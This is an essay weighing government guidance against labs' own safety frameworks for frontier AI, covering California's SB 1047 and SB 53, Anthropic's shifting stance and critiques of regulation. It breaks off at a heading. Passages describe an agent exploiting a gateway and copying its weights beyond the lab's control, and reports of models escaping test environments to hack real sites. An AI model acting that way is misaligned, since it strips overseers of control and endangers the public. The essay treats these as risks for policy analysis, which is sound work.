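# Agency Guidance or Lab Self-Direction: Which Does More to Reduce Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI

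## What agency guidance and lab self-direction are

Agency guidance and lab self-direction are two ways to decide what precautions the developers of the most capable AI models take against a catastrophe. Under agency guidance, a public body states what developers should do about safety, sometimes only as advice and sometimes with legal consequences for developers that don't follow it. Under self-direction, the developer (often called a lab) chooses its own safety measures and decides when to release a model, and no public body can override its decisions.

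Labs wrote the first rules themselves, before legislators acted. The AI company Anthropic released a safety policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a state agency to issue annual guidance on preventing catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country.

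A good-faith objection to all such efforts is that a new agency may give poor guidance, while the labs know their own systems, do not want a disaster, and so may make better decisions without government involvement. The strength of this objection depends partly on what "guidance" means, since the word can cover anything from publishing advice to vetoing a lab's plans.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

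Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) popularized the term in *Frontier AI Regulation*, applying it to highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and many precautions have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model has them. They conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute. California's legislators used computing power as a proxy, setting the threshold at more than 10^26 operations in training.

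Catastrophic risk is the chance that misuse of a model, or loss of control over it, causes mass casualties or comparably large damage. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the legal database AGORA, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That threshold is low compared with the worst cases that people in the field discuss, such as an engineered pandemic. The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, so it covers only the danger that the model adds.

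Misuse could involve someone with an undergraduate degree in biology who wants to start a pandemic. Published papers contain part of what such a person would need, but laboratory work often fails, and a novice working alone has no experienced colleague to ask why. A model that can answer those questions may make a hopeless project feasible. Magic, one of the smaller companies in METR's comparison, describes almost exactly this case in its policy, where a non-expert can synthesise a viable pandemic agent with the model's help.

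In a loss-of-control case, nobody intends the harm. Imagine a lab that leaves an AI agent (a model with tools, able to act over many steps) working overnight on a long programming task. The agent finds a badly configured gateway, reaches the open internet through it and copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a rented server. A second copy now runs where the lab cannot watch it or switch it off. The escape alone kills no one, but if the copy went on to attack a power grid, the lab could not stop it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), advises labs to design their security on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". ("Super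 intelligence" is the term these agencies now use for AI.) The agencies count an incident as a loss of control only when neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act as it did, so an incident in which a hacker hijacks an agent counts as misuse.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. SB 1047 used the term "safety and security protocol" for a similar document. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do and are paired with the protections the lab must have in place once a model can do them. Labs also promise when they will test, how they will guard the model's weights against theft, and who inside the company will check that staff follow the policy. The documents vary a good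 deal. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks shows how this works. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety policy, capabilities can rate as High or Critical. A High rating means that OpenAI will not release the model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A Critical rating means that safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, with no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given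 only a general goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for an unreleased model, Astra, and began to test its safeguards more rigorously and tighten its internal handling of the model, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026). On September 3, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it was the first to reach the Critical threshold. The accompanying safeguards included stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved checkpoints and monitoring of its tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

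The framework therefore had real effects, but it left open the hard judgment of what counts as "sufficiently". OpenAI wrote the two conditions and judged that Astra met them. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what level of safeguard is enough. The dispute over agency guidance is largely about how much say, if any, people outside the company should have in that last judgment.

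### From advice to veto

Published advice is the weakest form of official influence. The clearest current example is the federal guidance on agent incidents, in which NIST, NSA and CISA list ten practices, from limiting what an agent can reach to notifying the government when something goes wrong. All ten are voluntary, so a lab that ignores them breaks no rule. Such advice can still matter, because engineers may learn from it and an auditor or a worried employee can compare the lab's conduct with it.

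Legislators can go further and require developers to consider the guidance. The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), provided that a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from several bodies, including the federal AI Safety Institute and California's Government Operations Agency. The bill required the state agency to issue its guidance by January 2027 and yearly after that. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose members could have no financial interest in the companies it regulated, had to approve the guidance first.

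The duty to consider the guidance was weak, since a developer could arguably have complied by studying the guidance, rejecting it and recording its reasons. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care, and it listed four factors for a court to weigh in deciding whether they had: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of labs with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Following the guidance was not one of the factors, though a judge assessing a protocol's quality would probably have wanted to know how far it departed from the guidance and why.

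A safe harbour gives labs a stronger reason to follow guidance, because a lab that does so is presumed to have met its legal duty. SB 53 has a narrow one that covers only the reporting of safety incidents. A developer may choose to follow federal guidance that the state has designated, and it counts as compliant for as long as it does so. Safe harbours are voluntary, but even mediocre guidance can attract labs that would otherwise have to be ready to defend their own methods in court.

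Binding rules, unlike guidance, must be followed. SB 1047 gave the Government Operations Agency the task of issuing both. The agency was to issue guidance on how to prevent catastrophic harm and binding requirements for how independent auditors should carry out their yearly audit of each developer. A developer could weigh the guidance and decide against it, but auditors had to follow the audit requirements. Many binding safety rules set a floor, a minimum level of precaution that a developer must meet and may exceed.

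The power to stop a release is at the far end of the range, and it comes in two forms with different defaults. SB 1047 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and the state's Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the prohibition. A release would therefore go ahead unless an official acted in time and persuaded a judge. Under a licensing system, which Anderljung and colleagues discuss as one option, the lab can't release a model until the regulator approves it. Both are forms of pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders that apply to inadequate precautions before any damage has occurred. In SB 1047 the court order was the stronger instrument for this purpose, because the Attorney General could seek one over any violation, while the bill's largest fines applied only to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

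### Degrees of self-direction

Self-direction also varies in strength. In its strongest form, a lab keeps its safety rules private or has none in writing, and outsiders learn of its decisions only from the products it releases. Most leading labs worked this way until 2023.

Publishing a policy lets outsiders compare a lab's conduct with its promises, but the lab can still change those promises. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced the third version, and the company's public log (Anthropic, 2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. In one entry, from October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the policy's three-month interval ran out. The new version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic's reason was that a tight deadline leads to rushed and worse testing,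 which may well be true. Still, Anthropic itself extended the deadline it had missed, and the public knows this only because the company chose to disclose it.

A promise to a government can add some political pressure. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

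The law can also require a lab to follow its own commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A court can enforce the framework but cannot require a stronger one. This is still self-direction because the lab writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

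### Who issues guidance today

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the main source of agency guidance in the United States, an office that began as the AI Safety Institute. CAISSI helps industry develop voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST has announced that CAISSI's next document, a draft on measuring how much a model adds to a user's abilities, is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and advises on safeguards, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that the government that set it up held back from regulating frontier development itself. The European Union's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, which has a code of practice for their developers.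 Under California's SB 53, an emergency services office receives incident reports, a technology department advises on whom the law should cover, and the Attorney General can sue. SB 53 gives none of them the task of writing guidance on precautions, which SB 1047 had assigned to the Government Operations Agency.

### Two questions that the debate often merges

People who argue over agencies and labs are often answering different questions. Some ask which would make better decisions on average if only one could decide. Others ask whether the risk falls when a lab considers an agency's guidance alongside its own judgment. That guidance can be useful even if the agency's judgment is worse than the lab's.

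As an invented example, suppose that a lab's own reviewers miss 10 of every 100 dangerous flaws and that an agency's reviewers, who know the system less well, miss 30. Handing the decision to the agency would triple the number of missed flaws. If both review the model and the lab fixes whatever either finds, only 3 in 100 get through, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the agency misses everything the lab misses, the second review achieves nothing and the figure stays at 10. And if the lab's staff grow careless because someone else is checking, and now miss 40, then 12 get past both reviews, more than the lab originally missed alone.

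Which question matters more depends on how binding the guidance is. If an agency only advises, or a developer only has to consider the advice, the lab still decides, so the second question is the relevant one. The first becomes more important as the agency's judgment starts to replace the lab's, for instance when a binding rule requires one testing method and the lab knows a better one. A minimum standard replaces less of the lab's judgment because it changes the behaviour only of labs that would otherwise have fallen below it.

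Anderljung and colleagues were answering the second question when they called industry self-regulation "an important first step" and argued that governments would have to help create standards and ensure that labs comply. Their argument does not depend on officials understanding models better than the engineers who build them. People who object to agency guidance usually start from the first question and claim that labs know more. Even if they are right, that is a much stronger argument against a veto than against advice. To show that bad advice raises the risk, they also have to explain why a lab that knows better and is free to ignore the advice would follow it anyway, or would neglect its own precautions because of it.

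## The argument for leaving the decision to labs

The fullest case against agency guidance came from a lab, Anthropic. In July 2024, while California's legislators were still amending SB 1047, it asked them to remove the agency the bill would have created and rely on liability instead. Less than two years later, its chief executive called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

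### What the Frontier Model Division would have done

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, though at first no model would have qualified. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the bill's threshold for computing power.

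Anthropic was responding to the July 3 text of the bill. That version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside California's Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and open-source developers. The Division's main task would have been to issue guidance, standards and best practices for preventing critical harms, and it would have had to review its guidance every 24 months. It would also have reviewed the certificates of compliance that developers had to submit each year under penalty of perjury, published anonymised incident reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

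The bill required developers to "consider" this guidance, which nobody had written yet. Ignoring it would have been riskier than that weak duty implies. Each developer had to have a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, and the Attorney General could sue over an inadequate one even if nobody had been hurt. For violations from 2026 onward, penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums are $10 million and $30 million. A court could order a shutdown only after some harm or theft, or if the danger was imminent. The officials who wrote the guidance would also have advised on whom to sue and proposed model jury instructions.

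### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

Anthropic (2024) set out its objections on July 23 in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The company offered to support the bill if legislators accepted all its amendments. Its case against the Division rests on five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows which safety practices work best, because the field is new and the answers are still a matter of original research.
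2. The agency's staff would have no first-hand experience of developing frontier models.
3. The agency's guidance may therefore be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.
4. Wrong guidance, once companies have to satisfy it, locks the industry into bad practice.
5. Developers that expect to be liable for a catastrophe will search for effective precautions, and their knowledge of their own systems makes them better at finding them.

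Anthropic concluded that the state should let labs decide what goes in their safety plans, but require them to publish the plans and be honest about them. It also concluded that a lab should be liable if a defect in its plan contributes to a catastrophe.

The company cited its own safety policy as evidence that practice was unsettled. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. This is good evidence that rules written in advance tend to be faulty. It also counts against trusting whatever a lab writes, since the people who struggled had the first-hand experience that the agency would lack.

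Anthropic wrote that safety plans were still "wet clay" and that overly prescriptive rules could lock in poor methods for a long time. It was discussing a different clause, which required developers to describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, but the same worry applies to guidance. Guidance would have been reviewed every 24 months, so bad advice could have outlasted several generations of models.

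Leaving the decision to labs could reduce risk even if labs are right no more often than officials. If five labs try five methods, some will fail, but those labs can copy what works elsewhere, whereas an agency's mistake can affect all five at once. The size of this advantage depends on how quickly a lab finds out that it was wrong. A lab can learn within days that users have found a way around a filter. It gets much less evidence about whether its precautions would stop an engineered pandemic, because it can't start one to find out. Labs are therefore likely to learn faster than an agency about the parts of safety they can test, but their advantage is smaller for the rare, very large harms that the bill was meant to prevent.

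### Self-direction with and without liability

Anthropic defended a deterrence approach, in which developers choose their own precautions and pay if a catastrophe follows. It denied that "the private sector has adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively" and asked for legislation to strengthen those incentives.

Under Anthropic's amendments, the state could have acted before any harm only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a plan, made materially false statements about the plan, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would have weighed the quality of the plan in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could have shared liability even if a terrorist had misused its model. Anthropic defended this by arguing that a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product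 to plan an attack, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

People also make a stronger claim, that a lab's own wish to avoid a disaster is enough and that neither an agency nor new liability is necessary. Anthropic's letter does not support this claim, which would mean having no statute, whereas Anthropic argues for one with publication duties and liability. Anyone who makes the stronger claim has to answer what Leung, in *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, calls the incentives argument, which holds that only states have an explicit mandate and incentive to provide public goods that nobody else will look after. Showing that labs know more than officials would not answer this argument, because a company can understand a danger well and still spend too little on preventing it.

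Even the version with liability has a weakness. Anthropic listed it as an advantage that "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk" could decline, at their own peril, to guard against dangers they did not believe in. But other people would bear most of the risk, and liability deters developers only to the extent that they expect the harm to happen.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and that a $1 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $10 million, so the precaution is well worth its price. A developer that puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 expects to pay only $100,000 in damages and skips the precaution. Although the developer is rational and able to pay, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't change its decision, because its estimate is wrong. A requirement imposed in advance would have worked, provided that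 the officials who wrote it had a better estimate.

### The replies

Critics of the letter pointed out in 2024 that courts would also lack expertise. Under Anthropic's proposal, a judge or jury would decide whether a lab's safety plan fell short of best practice, and neither is likely to know more about machine learning than an agency that can at least hire specialists. Courts do have some advantages. By the time of a trial, everyone knows which precaution failed, and both sides can call expert witnesses. But if best practices do not exist yet, as Anthropic maintained, it is hard to see how a court could measure a plan against them, and a developer might learn what it should have done only from the verdict.

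Another reply was that money can't remedy some harms. A court can make a company pay for a damaged power station, but it can't bring back the victims of a pandemic, and the largest catastrophes would cost more than any developer could pay. Anthropic's amendments would also have removed the main way to correct a bad plan early. If a lab had published a clearly inadequate testing plan, described it honestly and followed it, the Attorney General could not have acted until harm was imminent or had already happened. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

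An agency also needs time to hire and train people, so if legislators wait to create one until practice settles, its first useful guidance will come well after practice has settled.

A year later, the legal scholar Peter Salib answered similar objections from other critics of SB 1047 in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025). These critics had complained that the requirements were vague and that state governments had too few resources to enforce them. Salib replied that such complaints would count against almost any law. He also argued that broad standards have some advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because companies can then choose their own. On this view, unsettled practice is a reason to give labs a flexible duty, but not a reason to wait for a catastrophe before enforcing it. Salib's defence fits the final bill better than the July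 text, which would have let the Division spell out more specific requirements under the developers' duties. Anthropic's complaint that the July text was prescriptive therefore had a basis.

### The amendments and the veto

Wiener gave Anthropic about half of what it wanted. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division and moved its main tasks, including issuing guidance, to the Government Operations Agency. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and he replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. The state would still have issued guidance, but with a much weaker threat of penalties.

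On August 21, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that Anthropic now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic still worried that the Government Operations Agency could influence labs indirectly through its rules for auditors, and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred. Amodei maintained that AI companies were "currently better positioned than most other actors" to work out which practices prevent risk. But he wrote that a prescriptive framework could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, as it often does in aerospace and car manufacturing.

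Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, for reasons largely unrelated to Anthropic's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote approvingly of the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing. He did not argue that the decision should rest with the labs, although his veto left it with them.

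### Anthropic's change of position

A year later, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and said that it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. The new bill required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which was much of what the company had requested in 2024. California adopted the part of Anthropic's proposal that let labs choose their own precautions, but left out the clause on liability for catastrophes, which was meant to make them choose well.

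In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 10, 2026), Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. He wrote that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards. He defended his earlier caution by arguing that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take.

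In a footnote, he drew on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. If a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95 percent of its compliance effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. The figure looks more like an illustration than a measurement. Anthropic's own specialists wrote those requirements, so the flaws came from writing them early rather than from a lack of first-hand experience. A lab can revise its policy within weeks, and legislators usually can't revise a statute that fast. Of the 2024 premises, lock-in is therefore a better objection to official rules than the inexperience of officials. It is a weaker objection to advice, which an agency can rewrite without a vote.

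Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would draw accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. By August, the investor David Sacks was saying that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026), a reference to the office that issues driving licences in many American states and is known for bad service. Anthropic had itself warned against an inept agency in 2024, and now had to answer much the same warning. Its motives deserve scrutiny in both years, but they do not settle whether an agency would give good guidance.

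The government also did not wait for a new law. On June 12, two days after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Officials had overridden a lab's decision about who could use its models, at least for foreign users.

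### Whether the change refutes the argument

In 2024, Amodei said that prescriptive rules might suit in two to three years, once best practices were better established. He called for binding rules in 2026, a little less than two years later, but gave a different reason. He wrote that the risks were "clearly here", and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier AI posed a serious danger to cybersecurity. His 2024 condition was at best partly met. In the policy framework that accompanied his essay, Anthropic (2026) described the evaluation and governance of frontier AI as a young discipline and acknowledged that a mature system of independent evaluators did not yet exist.

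Anthropic also kept some of its earlier distrust of agencies. It suggested several safeguards, including a rule that the agency could act only on listed failures and never on its own assessment of risk. This is consistent with the July 2024 letter, because officials may be able to recognise that a model has failed a safety test without knowing how best to make it safe. Anthropic conceded more on timing. It had opposed broad penalties before any harm occurred, but it now wanted the government to have the stronger power of stopping a release before any harm occurred.

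The premises about uncertainty therefore still hold after the change, but they give less support for waiting. While dangerous models are far off, bad rules may well do more damage than a few years without rules. As the models get closer, the expected harm from waiting rises and can exceed the harm from bad rules, even if nobody has learned much more about which precautions work.

In his August 2024 letter, Amodei expected that serious misuse might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that practice might be settled enough for prescriptive rules in as little as two to three. If misuse had become possible after one year and practice had settled after three, there would have been two years in which models could enable a catastrophe and nobody was ready to write the rules. Unsettled practice is no reason to think that labs would get through those two years safely. Expecting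 them to do so means assuming that they know enough to choose good precautions and have enough reason to pay for them.

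## How guidance could lower the risk, and how bad guidance could raise it

Agency guidance lowers or raises the risk of a catastrophe only if it leads some lab to take better or worse precautions. If officials recommend a useless test and every lab ignores them, the risk stays the same.

### How guidance could lower the risk

Guidance may make the most difference at the least careful lab. Suppose, using invented figures, that four labs each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth has a 1 percent chance. The total is about 1.4 percent. Excellent advice that halved the risk at the four careful labs would cut the total by 0.2 percentage points, while mediocre advice that only brought the fifth lab up to their level would cut it by 0.9. The guidance would only have to improve on what the worst lab already does, which is much easier than improving on the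 best. Some labs have obvious gaps, since a quarter of the safety policies that METR compared had no capability thresholds.

An agency can also pass on what one lab has learned to others. Labs have reasons to keep quiet about their safety work, since describing a good method may reveal how a product works and admitting a past failure may be embarrassing. Officials who talk to several labs can share the lesson without naming the lab. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere met in May 2026 to discuss how organisations handle AI incidents and where they are unprepared. Officials need to recognise a good practice when they hear about one, but they don't need to know more than a lab's engineers.

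Guidance can help people inside a lab who already want more caution. A safety researcher who asks for two more weeks of testing is asking managers to put one employee's judgment ahead of a launch date. If a public body has recommended the testing, the managers also have to consider how skipping it would look to a court or a journalist. The recommendation may therefore help persuade them even if it contains nothing the researcher didn't already know.

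Finally, a requirement can remove the competitive disadvantage of taking a precaution. A lab that delays a release by a month while its rivals go ahead may lose customers, but if they all delay, each keeps roughly the same market position. Labs may skip a precaution they all consider worthwhile, even though they would accept it if it applied to everyone. Advice does little to solve this problem, because a lab that follows it alone may still lose customers.

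### Useless compliance and false assurance

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), uses very short stories to describe several ways heavy regulation could backfire. 1a3orn did not expect every story to come true.

In one story, a safety researcher named Alice worries that her team has not fully explored a new model's capabilities. Her manager tells her to drop the matter and work on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, because the regulator won't approve a launch until the lab fixes it. Everyone involved knows that the rules are out of date. The manager uses an official requirement to overrule Alice, though it was supposed to help people like her.

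1a3orn expected such misdirected effort to be far more common in reality, though usually a little better hidden. 1a3orn supported this only briefly, pointing to institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects, and remarking that there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as theorists. If so, whichever theory legislators adopt will probably be wrong in places.

How much this harms safety depends on whose time the lab spends on compliance. Alice's employer gives the paperwork to the same people who would otherwise look for dangers. A commenter on a similar forum post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, expected compliance to take resources from making models more capable, which would slow development. Both could happen, but 1a3orn's scenario seems more likely when the rules are detailed, because technical requirements need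 technical staff and people who can tell whether a model is dangerous are scarce.

Alice is worried about her model even though it has passed the standard safety checks. Someone less careful might have taken the pass as proof that the model was safe. Such false assurance, where people trust a check more than they should, might lead a lab to cut its own tests or a legislator to drop a stronger bill. Governor Newsom had a similar fear about SB 1047. But this risk should be compared with what people would believe without an official check, when they would often have only the lab's own statement that its model is safe, which can be just as misleading. An agency can reduce the problem by saying plainly which dangers a check does not cover.

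### When a floor becomes a ceiling

A minimum standard leaves labs free to do more, but a safe harbour, which gives labs legal protection for following the guidance, can remove their reason to. Suppose an official test catches 60 percent of dangerous flaws, while a lab's own test costs more and catches 80 percent. If the lab has to pay for harm from the flaws it misses, it has a reason to keep the better test. Under a safe harbour, it can switch to the official test, save money and reduce its legal risk, even though its models would be more dangerous.

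This is the clearest case in which official advice could make a careful lab worse. The problem depends on the legal protection, however, and legislators can offer guidance without that protection. They can also withhold it from a lab that knew the official test was inadequate, although proving what a lab knew may be hard. SB 53 avoids most of the problem because its safe harbour covers only incident reporting.

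### Lock-in and shared mistakes

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer and lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that "regulation invites path dependency," meaning that early rules shape what comes later. If legislators act before they understand the technology, they may target the wrong problem or choose the wrong tool. Ball's example of a bad tool is a threshold based on the computing power used in training. He expects such thresholds to age poorly and would rather regulate companies than individual models.

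Ball also worried about concentrated power. He thought an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a very big problem for everyone else, and that models anyone can download and modify might help prevent this. Early rules could damage these open models before anyone knows whether society needs them. Ball admitted that he might be wrong and that open models might turn out to be terrible. He thought nobody knew enough yet to take big steps.

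Ball's argument is weaker against small measures. He accepted that governments could "do small things now", and he favoured steps that people are unlikely to regret whatever happens. He also said governments are best placed to deal with catastrophic risks, since markets, insurance and liability may not handle very unlikely disasters efficiently. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53 a year later, after the new "reasoning" models impressed him. So he objects mainly to ambitious rules, and he does not conclude that labs should decide everything for themselves.

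Bad practice can also become entrenched without any regulation. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies now relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and contain models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). He said this was because the tests produce more data than researchers can sift through. Cybersecurity and AI experts told Johnson's publication that a mix of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best. If they are right, the labs had settled on an inferior method, apparently on their own.

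The events of that summer also bear on Anthropic's 2024 worry that an agency's mistake could spread across the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. According to Johnson, experts said the environments lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring tools. The causes may have differed, and a single official method could still have made the labs more alike, but competing labs ended up with similar gaps even though each made its own decisions.

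The danger of a shared mistake is greatest when guidance specifies exactly how to do something. If every lab runs the same official test, they all miss the same flaws. But if the guidance only recommends that outsiders attack a lab's controls to find weaknesses, different outsiders will try different things.

### Moving the work out of reach

In another of 1a3orn's stories, a frightened American government shuts down the leading labs. Researchers move to countries such as India and Australia, and work continues in China. One to four years later, the technology is as advanced as it was before the ban, but much of the research now takes place in countries that care less about safety. 1a3orn did not think this exact sequence was likely.

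Labs could also hide the work without moving it. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that companies will pass off dangerous new models as slightly improved old ones to avoid the cost of recertifying them. The post cites Boeing's 737 MAX as a precedent. One commenter agreed that the episode showed signs of regulatory capture, but said air travel is extremely safe overall because governments regulate it heavily.

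1a3orn also expected regulators to favour companies they already know. In this story, a small team can't get permission to use enough computing power for a harmless experiment on how models work, while well-connected defence contractors get approval. The risk rises because the excluded team would have done useful safety research.

Each of these stories depends on an official who can forbid something or make it expensive. A lab has no reason to move to another country to escape advice it can ignore. The stories are therefore good arguments for keeping bans and licences narrow, but they have little bearing on guidance.

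### Whether a bad rule is better than none

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubted that governments would act from better motives than companies. When a commenter on the essay asked why anyone should trust firms that care only about the next quarter's profit, Tabarrok answered that firms consider the future because it affects the value of their assets. A retiring farmer will not exhaust the soil in his last season, because he wants a good price for the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell.

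The analogy works for damage that lowers the value of the farm but not for damage to other people, since a buyer may pay full price for a farm that has poisoned a river downstream. Tabarrok granted that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, and said the question was whether governments could be relied on to improve them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but want to try it because they think leaving the most advanced AI unregulated is even more dangerous. Richard Ngo, another participant, distrusted this reasoning. He argued that the best hope for people who expect disaster is that they are mistaken, so they should avoid drastic steps that would do great damage in that case. He feared that strong regulation could itself cause a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments proved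 worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who is likely to die without it.

They were arguing mostly about strong measures. Kokotajlo himself thought many of the proposals then under discussion were at high risk of capture by the industry. His minimal proposal was that labs tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they expect those systems to behave as intended. That would avoid most of the dangers above, because no official would choose the precautions.

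### What changes when labs may ignore the guidance

An agency could recommend a minimum standard that labs may exceed or ignore. This would avoid some of the possible harms of guidance but also reduce some of its possible benefits.

| Effect of the guidance | If labs may ignore it | If it binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the least careful lab | Weak, since that lab may ignore it | Strong, if officials enforce it |
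| Spreads a good practice | Yes | Yes |
| Supports a lab's safety staff | Somewhat | Strongly, if the rule is a good one |
| Removes the competitive cost | Hardly at all | Yes, among the labs it covers |
| Diverts effort to useless compliance | Little | Possibly a lot |
| Creates false assurance | Possible | Possible |
| Turns into a ceiling | Only with a safe harbour | Only if compliance also protects the lab from liability |
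| Locks in poor practice | Less likely | More likely |
| Spreads one mistake to every lab | Possible | More likely |
| Drives work abroad or out of view | Very unlikely | Possible, if the rule is costly |

Even when guidance is voluntary, it can create false assurance, because people can overrate a recommendation as easily as a rule. It can also lead labs to share the same mistakes, because a lab may follow poor advice even when it knows better. Official methods are free and ready to use, and an employee who follows one is unlikely to be blamed if it fails. Customers, insurers and auditors may also start to expect compliance, which can make the advice hard to refuse even if the law hasn't changed.

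In the invented example above, most of the benefit came from changing the behaviour of the least careful lab, which is also the lab least likely to read the advice. So although non-binding guidance is fairly safe, it may achieve little.

### The October 2026 practices

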